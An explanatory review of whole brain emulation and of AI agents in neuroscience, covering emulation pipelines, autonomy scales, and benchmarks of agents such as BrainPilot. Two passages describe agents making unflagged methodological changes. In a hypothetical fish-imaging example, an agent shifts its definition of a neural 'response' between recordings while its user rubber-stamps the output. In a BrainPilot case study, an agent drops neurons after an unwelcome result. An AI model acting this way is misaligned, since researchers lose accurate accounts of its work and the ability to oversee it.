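# Narrow tools and autonomous AI scientists in whole brain emulation research

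## What is whole brain emulation, and why was it expected to need only narrow tools?

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for reproducing the workings of a particular brain in a computer. Researchers would record and scan the brain, work out from the data how its cells connect and respond, and run a model of those cells as software. Nobody has yet completely emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons, though methods for collecting the necessary data have improved greatly since the 2000s.

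Neuroscientists want such models so they can experiment on them freely, and clinicians hope to test treatments on them. Emulation also attracts people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Some of them see emulation as a way to get powerful minds in software without designing a new kind of mind. They expect the work to need only narrow tools, AI systems that each perform one specified task on one kind of data.

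### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, took the term from computer science. A simulation, in their usage, mimics the outward results of a system. An emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results. They also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), receives an input I and produces an output O(t), with

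x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model with update rule F simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same as the system's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain probably can't meet the strict standard, because brains are likely to contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise a brain tolerates anyway.

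*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Two other kinds of model come close to emulation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes an "embodied digital twin" as a network that learns to predict recorded brain activity and behaviour, and then controls a virtual body. Its parts need not correspond to particular neurons and synapses. Brain-inspired AI is even further from emulation, because engineers borrow a useful principle from brains in general, such as the robustness of perception, without copying any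 individual brain.

How much a model must contain to qualify is partly a matter of convention. On the 2025 report's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set out criteria for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses through which they signal;
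- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without internal geography;
- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

The website defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume, while the text of the report sets the threshold at 90% of neurons. A model that meets the minimum counts as a candidate, but that doesn't establish how faithful it is. In his essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the project, argues that any viable emulation must also include both modulatory systems, such as hormones, and changes in wiring that result from activity.

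### From a brain to a checked model

The work runs through nine stages.

1. Preserve: chemical fixatives lock the fine structure of a dead brain in place. A stable block of tissue comes out.
2. Image: machines cut the block into sections tens of nanometres thick and scan each with an electron microscope, or laboratories swell the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve it. The product is a stack of images that shows individual synapses.
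3. Segment: software aligns the images into one volume and marks which parts belong to which cell. Out come traced neurons and fragments of neurons, with mistakes.
4. Proofread: people, with help from software, join the fragments that belong together and separate cells that the tracing has fused. This yields the connectome.
5. Record activity: sensors or electrodes in a living animal produce a record of which neurons were active and when. If one animal is to supply both wiring and activity, this stage has to come before preservation.
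6. Set parameters: modellers combine the connectome, the recordings and any molecular labels. They obtain numbers for their equations, such as how readily a neuron fires and how strong a synapse is.
7. Simulate: a computer takes the equations and a starting state and advances them step by step. The output is the activity of every model neuron over time.
8. Embody: a virtual or robotic body turns that activity into movement and feeds sensory signals back to the model. The output is behaviour.
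9. Validate: researchers compare the model with activity they held back from the fitting, with the animal's behaviour, and with its response to interventions such as silencing a neuron. They get a measure of fidelity and, where the model fails, a guide to what they should measure next.

### How far the field has come

Progress is very uneven across species. The table gives the position as Zanichelli and colleagues described it in 2025.

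| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Activity recording | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten connectomes | About half of the neurons | Models with bodies reproduce basic movement |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to follow single firings | Mostly models of single circuits |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Proofread connectomes for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain model predicts responses in feeding and grooming |
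| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Up to about a million cortical neurons | Models of cortical regions |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Very small areas, in clinical settings | Human-scale feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The most advanced models are less complete than their neuron counts suggest. Schons describes the fly model, which a group at Berkeley published in 2024. The researchers fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons, let the activity spread through the connectome, and found firing patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model does not fly, court or learn. For the human brain, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000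 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the run is evidence about computing power but provides very little evidence about whether anyone can copy a human brain.

Even a brain as small as the worm's can be hard to emulate. Its wiring has been public since 1986, yet no laboratory has recorded all the worm's neurons at once, partly because software loses track of the cells as the animal bends and twists.

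In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, reported that scientists expected full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly within three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. One of its investigators, Anton Arkhipov, is an author of the 2025 report, so the forecast comes from inside the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goals of brain emulation, and that the total is probably no more than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

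### Why narrow tools seemed enough

The expectation that narrow tools would be enough grew out of a hypothesis in the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom argue there that emulating a brain requires a database of low-level facts about its parts and knowledge of the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but little understanding of the brain as a whole. Researchers would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if coherent oscillations help the brain to bind concepts together, a model with correct neurons and connections will produce those oscillations whether or not its builders know what they are for.

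The roadmap breaks the project into twenty capabilities under scanning, translation and simulation, including removing noise, tracing cells, identifying synapses and estimating parameters. One of its milestones is an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a running model without major human intervention. In Sandberg and Bostrom's view, emulation at least had a well-defined goal, while AI research had no clear measure of how far it was from success.

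None of this was yet an argument about safety. The 2007 workshop behind the roadmap deliberately left social and ethical questions aside, and the case for narrow tools is only implicit in the text. It runs roughly as follows. An emulation gets its abilities and values from the person whose brain it copies, so engineers don't have to specify them. Copying a brain requires measuring its parts and their local rules. Those measurements can be divided into bounded tasks, each with a definite input and output, and people can check the results against known answers. A program that traces cell membranes in images, for example, needs no goal beyond that task. So nobody has to design a machine that pursues broad goals of its own.

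The weakest step is the claim that all of the work divides in this way. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two phases, and narrow tools suit the later one well, because by then the methods work and the main job is to scale them up. In the earlier phase, researchers still have to find out which details matter and whether they can deduce a neuron's function from its structure. The whole approach assumes that below some level of detail the specifics stop affecting behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom admit that emulation may be infeasible if no such level exists. They also accept that the builders will need some functional understanding, if only to recognise relevant data and test the results.

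That earlier phase is not over. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as unresolved. The roadmap left such questions to a cycle of experiment and modelling, which in 2008 meant work by human scientists. The original expectation is therefore better read as narrow tools plus researchers who decide what to do with them.

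### Emulation as a safer path

Later writers turned the roadmap's engineering plan into a proposal about AI risk. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI, because they would have human values. She did not regard them as a stopping point, since emulated researchers could go on to build AGI, but they would have more time to design safety measures. If the leading project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of working time. Salamon was least sure that emulation could come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

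*First human upload as AI Nanny* cites six works from 2011 to 2017 for the suggestion that uploads or augmented humans could serve as a limited and safer form of AI. The paper's own plan also uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage.

As forecasts for AGI shortened, the argument shifted to speed. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presented emulation as software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", and asked whether a concerted effort could bring it forward. The strategy would work only if AGI was not extremely close, if emulation research could go much faster, and if the acceleration did not create other risks or ethical problems. Several speakers already counted on AI to help. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome thought that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models,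 could learn the structural "language" of the brain. David Dalrymple of Oxford mentioned using AI to fill in model parameters. In both proposals, AI has a defined job inside the pipeline, which fits the narrow-tool picture. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) restated the case for acceleration, this time with brain-computer interfaces alongside emulation.

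Supporters differ in how confident they are in the safety argument. Mineault and colleagues repeat the claim that a model of a human brain may inherit human-like values, or at least fail in human-like ways, but they note that humans wage war and show systematic biases. Schons writes that he first became interested in the subject because he wanted to limit harm from advanced AI, and that the pace of AI development has since made him less certain. He now puts more weight on the scientific uses.

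Other supporters want emulation so that people can keep up with general AI. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes emulation. Its founder, Randal Koene, asked whether emulation could let humanity match the speed and capacity of advancing machines. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations concerned with AI risk, doubted it, and said that little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars. Koene's aim assumes that general AI will be developed, so using it in emulation research would not defeat the purpose. Salamon's talk even raised the possibility of using a partially controlled AGI to obtain emulation, in which case AGI would come first, the reverse of the order that the narrow-tool argument assumes.

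## What separates a narrow tool from an autonomous AI scientist?

A laboratory can act on the case for narrow tools only if it can tell them from the kind of AI it hopes to avoid. "Narrow" and "autonomous" describe different properties, though people often use them as opposites. A system is narrow if it can do only one or a few kinds of task, and autonomous if it works with little human involvement. A driverless taxi is both narrow and autonomous, while a chatbot is neither, since it can discuss almost any subject but does nothing until somebody types a message.

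Researchers have no standard definition of "agent", as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out, so the word alone doesn't distinguish a narrow tool from an autonomous AI scientist. Even the leading AI companies emphasise different things. OpenAI emphasises that agents work independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic that a language model directs its own steps and use of software. Broadly, an agent is an AI system that pursues a given goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software or instruments. An AI scientist is an agent that carries out several parts of research, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data and writing up.

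Recent surveys of AI in science sort systems into ranked levels. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes three. A tool carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision, an analyst works within boundaries that people set, and a scientist forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry. A system that ranks high in one respect and low in another is hard to place on a single scale.

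### Tools that advise and agents that act

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a line between tools and agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. His example of a tool was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, adjust or ignore. Karnofsky reduced the distinction to two short sets of instructions:

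- Tool: calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data set D. Then summarise the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well.
- Agent: calculate which action A would maximise P, given D. Then execute A.

A tool and an agent do the same calculation, so a tool can be as intelligent as an agent. Karnofsky's tool also doesn't have to be narrow. He argued for AGI that runs in "tool mode", which he expected to be far safer because a program instructed only to display its results has no reason to deceive the person reading them.

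Karnofsky's tool also works from a fixed data set, D. If more data would improve the answer, the program reports what to collect and why, though programmers might let it collect some data itself in a few simple, safe ways. A route planner can easily work this way because it has the map before it starts. Research fits less well because each experiment produces data that bear on the next, so a system in tool mode would have to stop and hand over to a person after each one.

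Some readers thought the distinction between tools and agents was too weak to rely on. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread, one of them pointed out that simple scripts already check servers and send emails without asking anyone. Another parodied a tool whose entire report to the user is "press Enter for achieving peace". A user who presses Enter without understanding the plan loses the protection of tool mode, even though the program never acts by itself. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that competition tends to turn tools into agents.

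### Five dimensions

Karnofsky's test concerns who acts on an answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy and generality as separate properties, alongside efficacy and the complexity of a system's goals. For a laboratory, five dimensions cover most of what matters:

- breadth of competence: how many kinds of task the system can do;
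- choice of the next step: whether a person, a fixed program or the system itself makes it;
- time unattended: how long the system runs before anyone looks;
- reach: which files, networks and instruments it can read or change;
- objective: who decides what the work is for.

Breadth is hard to judge because software built for one field can run on a general-purpose model, one trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes scientific agents as highly domain-specific because they come with specialised databases and simulators, but the agents it surveys run on large language models.

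AI systems differ in how much control they have over the next step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) reproduces a scale that begins with ordinary code and a single call to a language model. A chain ranks higher, with a model producing output at several points in an order fixed by a person. In a state machine, which ranks higher still, the model chooses the steps from a set of actions that people supply. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) formally describes an agent that is given a goal G and a set of tools, and that follows a policy π (a rule for picking an action in a given situation) to select a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, a_T. Unlike the steps of a fixed script, which are all written beforehand, this sequence depends on what the agent finds as it works.

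According to Anthropic, the median turn (one stretch of unattended work) of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between September 2025 and February 2026. Clock time alone can mislead, though, because a segmentation program may run for days repeating one operation, while an agent may make dozens of consequential choices in half an hour.

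An agent may be able to do more than its list of approved tools suggests. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that write new tools when existing ones are not enough. An agent with permission to run any code it writes can do whatever its computer account allows. Some agents can also operate laboratory robots and sensors, although Zhou and colleagues find that most still work only with computation.

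People can set an objective at several levels, from a broad research question down to a single calculation. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, rates AI in research and development on a five-level scale. At level 4, the AI plans and carries out work within objectives that humans define, and at level 5 it also identifies the objectives. The report rates experimentation and deployment at level 4, but the design of learning algorithms and model architecture at level 2, never above 3. This unevenness is a reason to classify each task separately instead of giving a whole laboratory one grade.

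### A scale based on the human's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and vary only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

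| Level | User's role | What happens | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports | Direct all of the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Take over any of the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which literature to explore further | Give feedback and request changes |
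| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses sources and data, and asks only for passwords or sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the full report alone | Read the logs and switch the agent off |

A capable agent can therefore work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if its task is simple. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise grades what a system can do separately from what its owners allow it to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles to sort agents by risk.

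The scale doesn't measure breadth or reach. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background without supervision. They would say it has high autonomy but low agency (the capacity to carry out intended actions), and few people would worry about it.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen score. The least involvement needed to reach that score determines the level. This shows how much help the agent needs, but a laboratory would still have to find out how much help its staff actually give.

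### Four systems in a laboratory

The table below places four kinds of system on the five dimensions. The durations are typical, not fixed.

| System | Breadth | Next step | Time unattended | Reach | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that segments neurons | One task, one kind of image | Fixed program | Hours or days | Reads images, writes labels | People |
| Language model that judges one proposed correction | Broad model, one question | Fixed program | Seconds | Returns an answer | People |
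| Coding agent told to build an analysis | Broad | Agent | Minutes to hours | Files and programs, sometimes the network | People set the goal, the agent its subgoals |
| Agent that picks the next experiment | Narrow or broad | Agent | As long as the experiments last | Data and, directly or through staff, instruments | People set the question; the agent may choose hypotheses |

The segmentation network is the clearest example of a narrow tool. People choose its problem, the form of its inputs and outputs, its training data and its measure of success. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes predictive models in general this way.

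The second system could be a program that finds a place where the tracing software may have split a neuron in two, then sends a picture to a language model to check whether the fragments belong together. If a person reads the answer and makes the correction, the model is only advising. But if the program automatically joins the fragments whenever the answer is "yes", the model's answers change the connectome, which makes the system an agent by Karnofsky's test even though the model is unchanged.

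A coding agent receives a goal and returns a finished program. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* classifies this as partial autonomy because the agent returns control to the scientist after completing its predefined subgoal. But the program contains many small choices that the scientist may never look at, such as which trials to discard as noisy.

Those choices are at least reversible, because someone can redo the analysis on the same recordings. But an agent that picks the next experiment determines which recordings exist. If it uses an animal's last healthy hours on an uninformative stimulus, no later analysis can recover the missing data.

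### Two hard cases

The language model that judges corrections counts as a narrow tool because it has a single task and doesn't choose what to do next. But its narrowness comes from its harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a loop in which to act. With a different harness and a broader instruction, the same model could work as a coding agent without retraining. A new harness wouldn't turn the segmentation network into a coding agent, because that network has learned only to label images.

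So the laboratory has a narrow tool as long as the restriction stays in place, and engineers can make such restrictions stronger or weaker. The laboratory also needs someone to have already built a general-purpose model. A neuroscientist who wants an accurate connectome may not care about that, but a supporter who hoped emulation would make general AI unnecessary has good reason to care.

The opposite case is a specialised system that chooses experiments. King's main example is Adam, a "robot scientist" for studying what yeast genes do. Adam represented rival hypotheses in logic, selected experiments that would distinguish between them, and ran those experiments with laboratory robots. It then revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs and used the results of each round of tests to choose the next. King calls Eve the ancestor of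 today's "self-driving laboratories", which select, perform and analyse physical experiments within a defined domain.

In general form, a closed loop of this kind chooses

e* = argmax U(e | D), over all e in E,

where E is the set of possible experiments, D is the data so far, and U is a score such as the information an experiment should yield. It runs e*, adds the result to D and chooses again. This is almost exactly Karnofsky's agent, except that D grows with every round. Adam also formed and tested hypotheses, which makes it an AI scientist, if a very specialised one. Yet its designers could write down E and U in advance. A system built this way cannot invent an experiment outside the set or change what counts as a good result, and it needs no general-purpose model.

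Adam is therefore narrow and autonomous, while the confined language model is broad and has almost no autonomy. Emulation research could use systems like Adam wherever scientists can list the hypotheses and experiments beforehand. That is realistic for questions like which of several stimuli best distinguishes two models of a neuron. It is much less realistic for the question of which biological details an emulation must include, because scientists do not yet agree on which hypotheses and experiments to list.

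### How one task can drift

Drift is a gradual shift of decisions from people and fixed programs to agents, without any single decision to make the shift. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) describes how the human's role in data work changes as the agent becomes more autonomous, from doing the work to supervising it and finally to disengaging. A laboratory can move through these stages without planning to.

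Suppose a researcher records a fish's brain activity while showing it flashes of light, and needs a list of the neurons that respond. The list will help set the parameters of a model.

1. She writes a script that averages twenty flashes and lists each neuron whose activity rises more than three standard deviations above its resting level. She has chosen the threshold herself.
2. A software update breaks the script. She pastes the error message into a chatbot, reads the suggested repair and makes the change.
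3. Repairs become frequent, so she gives a coding agent access to the folder. It edits and reruns the script, and she reads every edit before accepting it.
4. One noisy recording yields almost no neurons. The agent tries four other definitions of "resting level" and "response" and ranks the results. She compares them and chooses one.
5. More noisy recordings arrive, and she always ends up accepting the top-ranked result. To keep the messages short, she asks for that list alone. She approves each one without looking at the method behind it.
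6. She turns on automatic approval so that the analysis can run overnight.

At step 5, the agent takes over from the researcher in deciding what counts as a response. It may use one definition for Monday's fish and another for Tuesday's, in which case the two lists would not be comparable. Step 6 removes only the researcher's signature. Nobody at the laboratory decided that an agent should define a response; the researcher had asked for shorter messages. The stated objective, a list of responsive neurons, stayed the same throughout, so someone who checked only the objective would not have noticed the change.

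A similar change separates levels 3 and 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. At level 3, an agent might ask what the user needs from a report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks for confirmation. Feng and colleagues raise the problem of "rubber stamping" at level 4, in which disengaged users approve actions without much care.

In 2012, Karnofsky suggested a more deliberate version of the process, in which programmers could let a tool skip particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. The researcher in the example relied only on her habit of agreeing with the agent, and never tested whether its top-ranked method was the right one.

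Data on Claude Code provide some evidence that people do hand over control in this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users shift from checking each action towards automatic approval. The Decoder notes that the longest sessions also lengthened steadily across several model releases, without the jumps expected if better models were the only cause. Anthropic attributes the trend partly to users' growing trust, and partly to more ambitious tasks and a better product. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent, and mostly concern software development, so they are only indirect evidence about neuroscience laboratories.

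But the same study found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to stop approving every step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. That can be a sensible use of attention if errors are visible while somebody is watching. In the fish example, however, the lists looked plausible, and by step 6 the work was running overnight.

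## What can the AI agents built for neuroscience do?

The researcher in the fish example handed over a single analysis, but several groups have built agents meant to do much more of a study, from reading the literature to writing the report. Their developers make similar claims, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. The best evidence comes from held-out data, which the agent could not use while it worked.

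### General research agents

Google's AI co-scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, both appeared in 2025 and set the pattern for later systems. A user gives the co-scientist a research goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A third ranks them by comparing pairs, and a fourth rewrites the strongest for the next round. Human specialists chose which suggestions to pursue, and laboratory staff ran the experiments.

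Robin's agents read the literature, propose experiments and candidate drugs, and analyse the data from each round to decide what to propose next. In its main demonstration, Robin suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, for a form of macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. People chose the disease and did all the lab work, and the evidence came from cells in a dish. *Nature* published papers on both systems in 2026.

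*Virtuous Machines* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system from August 2025 carried three psychology studies from hypothesis to manuscript. It needed no laboratory staff to run the experiment because it tested 288 people through an online platform. A study took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about 114 US dollars, not counting roughly 4,500 dollars in payments to participants.

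The system did only part of the work in the three studies. Its developers supplied tests of visual working memory, mental rotation and imagery that psychologists had already validated. Only the first study collected new data, and the other two reanalysed data from the same 288 people to test different hypotheses. All three found little or no relationship between the abilities they compared. These results may well be correct, but noisy measurements or a faulty analysis would give the same results, so they are weak evidence that the system did sound work.

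Wehr and colleagues consider the system comparable to experienced researchers in reasoning and rigour, but weaker in conceptual nuance. Some of the team work for Explore Science, the company that funded the project and owns the workflows. The success has limited relevance to emulation because recording a zebrafish's brain takes a live animal, a microscope and skilled staff, none of which an agent can obtain through a survey platform.

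### How BrainPilot works

BrainPilot, which a group led from Tsinghua University released in July 2026, is meant for brain science as a whole. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BrainPilot*, describe a team of six agents. The user instructs only the lead agent, called the principal investigator after the head of a laboratory. It splits the user's goal into subtasks, hands them to specialists and combines what they return. The specialists are:

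- a Librarian, which searches the literature and reports findings, gaps and possible hypotheses;
- an Experimentalist, which designs the procedure, the controls and the analysis plan;
- an Engineer, which writes and runs the code;
- a Writer, which drafts the report;
- an Auditor, which checks the draft before the user receives it.

BrainPilot is a harness, and it can run on several general-purpose models. The specialists differ in their instructions and tools, not in their training.

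Two stores of domain knowledge make the system specific to neuroscience. The first is a searchable collection of 7,233 books and papers, cut into short passages. When an agent sends a query, software retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the query and sorts them by relevance. Psychiatry accounts for 30% of the collection, and systems and imaging neuroscience for about 14%.

The second store is a library of 72 "skills". Each skill gives instructions, sometimes with working code, for a method such as separating the signals of neighbouring neurons in an electrode recording. Before an agent settles on any nontrivial method, it is supposed to search the library and follow a matching skill if there is one. Li and colleagues introduced the library because procedures and rules of thumb differ between laboratories and seldom appear in the literature that language models are trained on.

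BrainPilot also keeps a record of its work, called the Graph of Trace. After each subtask, the agent responsible reports what it produced, and a tool turns the report into an entry listing the resulting files and the earlier entries they depend on. Agents can add entries but cannot change old ones, and the researcher can inspect the record while the work continues. However, the entries come from the agents' own reports. If BrainPilot had analysed the fish recordings, a researcher could have learned from the record that the definition of a "response" was shifting only if an agent had reported it and somebody had read that entry.

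The Auditor is designed only to compare each number, file reference and citation in the draft with the files from the session, and to mark it as confirmed, unverified or disputed. This can catch an invented result. But if the Engineer chooses an unsuitable method and the Writer copies the result correctly, the number will pass. Li and colleagues leave checks of method, statistics and interpretation largely to human experts.

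### How BrainPilot performed

Li and colleagues tested BrainPilot against two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They used three tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks, and four of their own, which they call BrainPilotBench. They ran the agents with up to four language models, and tested each combination with and without the domain knowledge. A program graded the files each agent produced against reference answers or data the agent had not seen.

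The table pools results from all three harnesses. Scores run from 0 to 1 but measure different things, so they are not comparable across tasks. A "failed" run produced nothing that the program could grade.

| Task | Source | Runs | Scores | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a mask that separates brain from skull, and judge its quality | Agents' Last Exam | 16 | 1.00 in ten runs, 0.00 in six | 0 |
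| Convert a map of a brain region to another resolution | Agents' Last Exam | 16 | 0.70 in 14 runs, 1.00 in two | 0 |
| Track neurons across a worm's whole brain | Agents' Last Exam | 16 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 4 |
| Find neurons that encode a mouse's position | BrainPilotBench | 14 | 0.33 to 1.00 | 2 |
| Predict pain from activity across the brain | BrainPilotBench | 14 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0 |
| Identify imagined movements from scalp recordings | BrainPilotBench | 14 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1 |
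| Identify sleep stages from scalp recordings | BrainPilotBench | 14 | 0.00 to 0.70 | 0 |

Neither benchmark includes tracing a connectome or building a model from one, which other groups have tried with fly data. The task closest to emulation is tracking the worm's neurons, and the agents did very badly at it. The score averages three measures, including how accurately the agent located the neurons and whether it kept track of which was which. The best score was 0.18, from Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. All four outright failures occurred in BrainPilot's own harness.

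Researchers who film a worm's brain have to follow each neuron from image to image before they can measure its activity. An agent that could do this reliably would be very useful, but the agents that Li and colleagues tested could not. The test did not compare them with software built for tracking, though, and the scores are for the models used in July 2026.

Almost every score comes from a single run, and the results on the mask task suggest that luck has a large effect on such scores. Five of eight combinations passed that task with the domain knowledge and five passed without it, but only two got the same result both times. The exception is BrainPilot's score on the mouse-position task, which is the better of two runs and so favours BrainPilot.

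The results also complicate the developers' claim that BrainPilot performs about as well as leading agents at lower cost. On Agents' Last Exam, it cost 5–56% as much as its rivals did with the same model, but it failed the worm task in three of the four comparisons. For example, Codex spent almost $20 on that task to score 0.10, while BrainPilot spent $0.32 with the same model and produced nothing usable. On BrainPilotBench, BrainPilot cost more than Claude Code with every model they shared. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cost 5.8 times as much and scored higher on two tasks, tied on one and scored slightly lower on the fourth.

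Domain knowledge was supposed to be BrainPilot's main advantage. On BrainPilotBench, switching it on raised eight scores, lowered 14 and left four unchanged. However, 15 of these 26 comparisons come from Codex and Claude Code, which hardly used the knowledge. Across all their runs, they searched the skill library once and opened no skill. Even so, one Claude Code run on the sleep task dropped from 0.65 to 0.00. BrainPilot's own agents searched for skills more often, and two of their scores rose, six fell and three stayed the same. Scores varied too much between runs to establish whether the knowledge helps or hurts. The experiment does show that agents with access to expert methods won't necessarily use them.

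Five case studies better show how BrainPilot works on longer problems. In one, it received the Allen Institute's recordings from eight visual areas of the mouse brain, with scores for each area's place in the anatomical hierarchy. It had to find ways to test whether the neurons' activity followed the same order. The prompt barred it from consulting the 2021 paper that had already answered the question, but it could still use anything its language model had learned about that paper in training.

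BrainPilot chose three measures, including how quickly neurons respond to a flash. A trial run on three sessions gave implausibly slow responses in two areas and the opposite of the expected trend. The agent attributed this to noise, excluded neurons that did not respond clearly, and ran the analysis on the full dataset. All three measures then rose along the hierarchy, as expected, but none of the correlations was statistically significant.

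This was competent troubleshooting, and it is on record. Choices like this also need an expert's attention, because the agent changed which neurons to count after seeing an unwelcome result. The slow responses were a good reason to suspect noise, but an agent that looks for errors only when a result is surprising will tend to confirm existing findings.

Li and colleagues present BrainPilot as a system that keeps people involved, and researchers can discuss the plan with the lead agent before work starts. The benchmarks test the agents working alone, so they don't show how much a researcher's involvement improves the results. One case study hints that the improvement could be large. On the imagined-movement data, where no benchmark run scored above 0.20, BrainPilot reached 0.49 on the same measure of agreement after a user asked it to redesign its model. But the conditions differed, so the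 user's request may not explain the higher score.

### Agents for brain scans and electrical recordings

Other agents work with only one family of data. *NeuroAgent* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that analyses brain scans, as does *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose agent is called NEXUS. *NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that analyses electrical recordings.

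| | NeuroAgent | NEXUS | NS-Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Several kinds of MRI, and PET scans | Structural and functional MRI | Scalp recordings (EEG), and firings recorded by electrodes in the brain |
| Agents | A planner and one agent for each kind of scan | A supervisor and four specialists | A planner, a coder, a controller and an interpreter |
| Built-in check | Are the output files complete and correctly structured? | Quality measures for every scan, then visual inspection of suspicious ones | Does the result beat a target score? |
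| Main claim | Separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people very well | Predicts diagnoses better than fixed workflows | Beats other agents on three datasets |
| Test behind it | Cross-validation | Held-out subjects | Repeated trials, with a separate held-out test of one component |

NeuroAgent prepares raw scans for analysis. This takes a long series of steps, including removing the skull from the image, correcting for head movement and aligning different scans. An agent writes and runs code for each step. If the code crashes, the agent reads the error message and tries again, and it refers problems it can't solve to a person.

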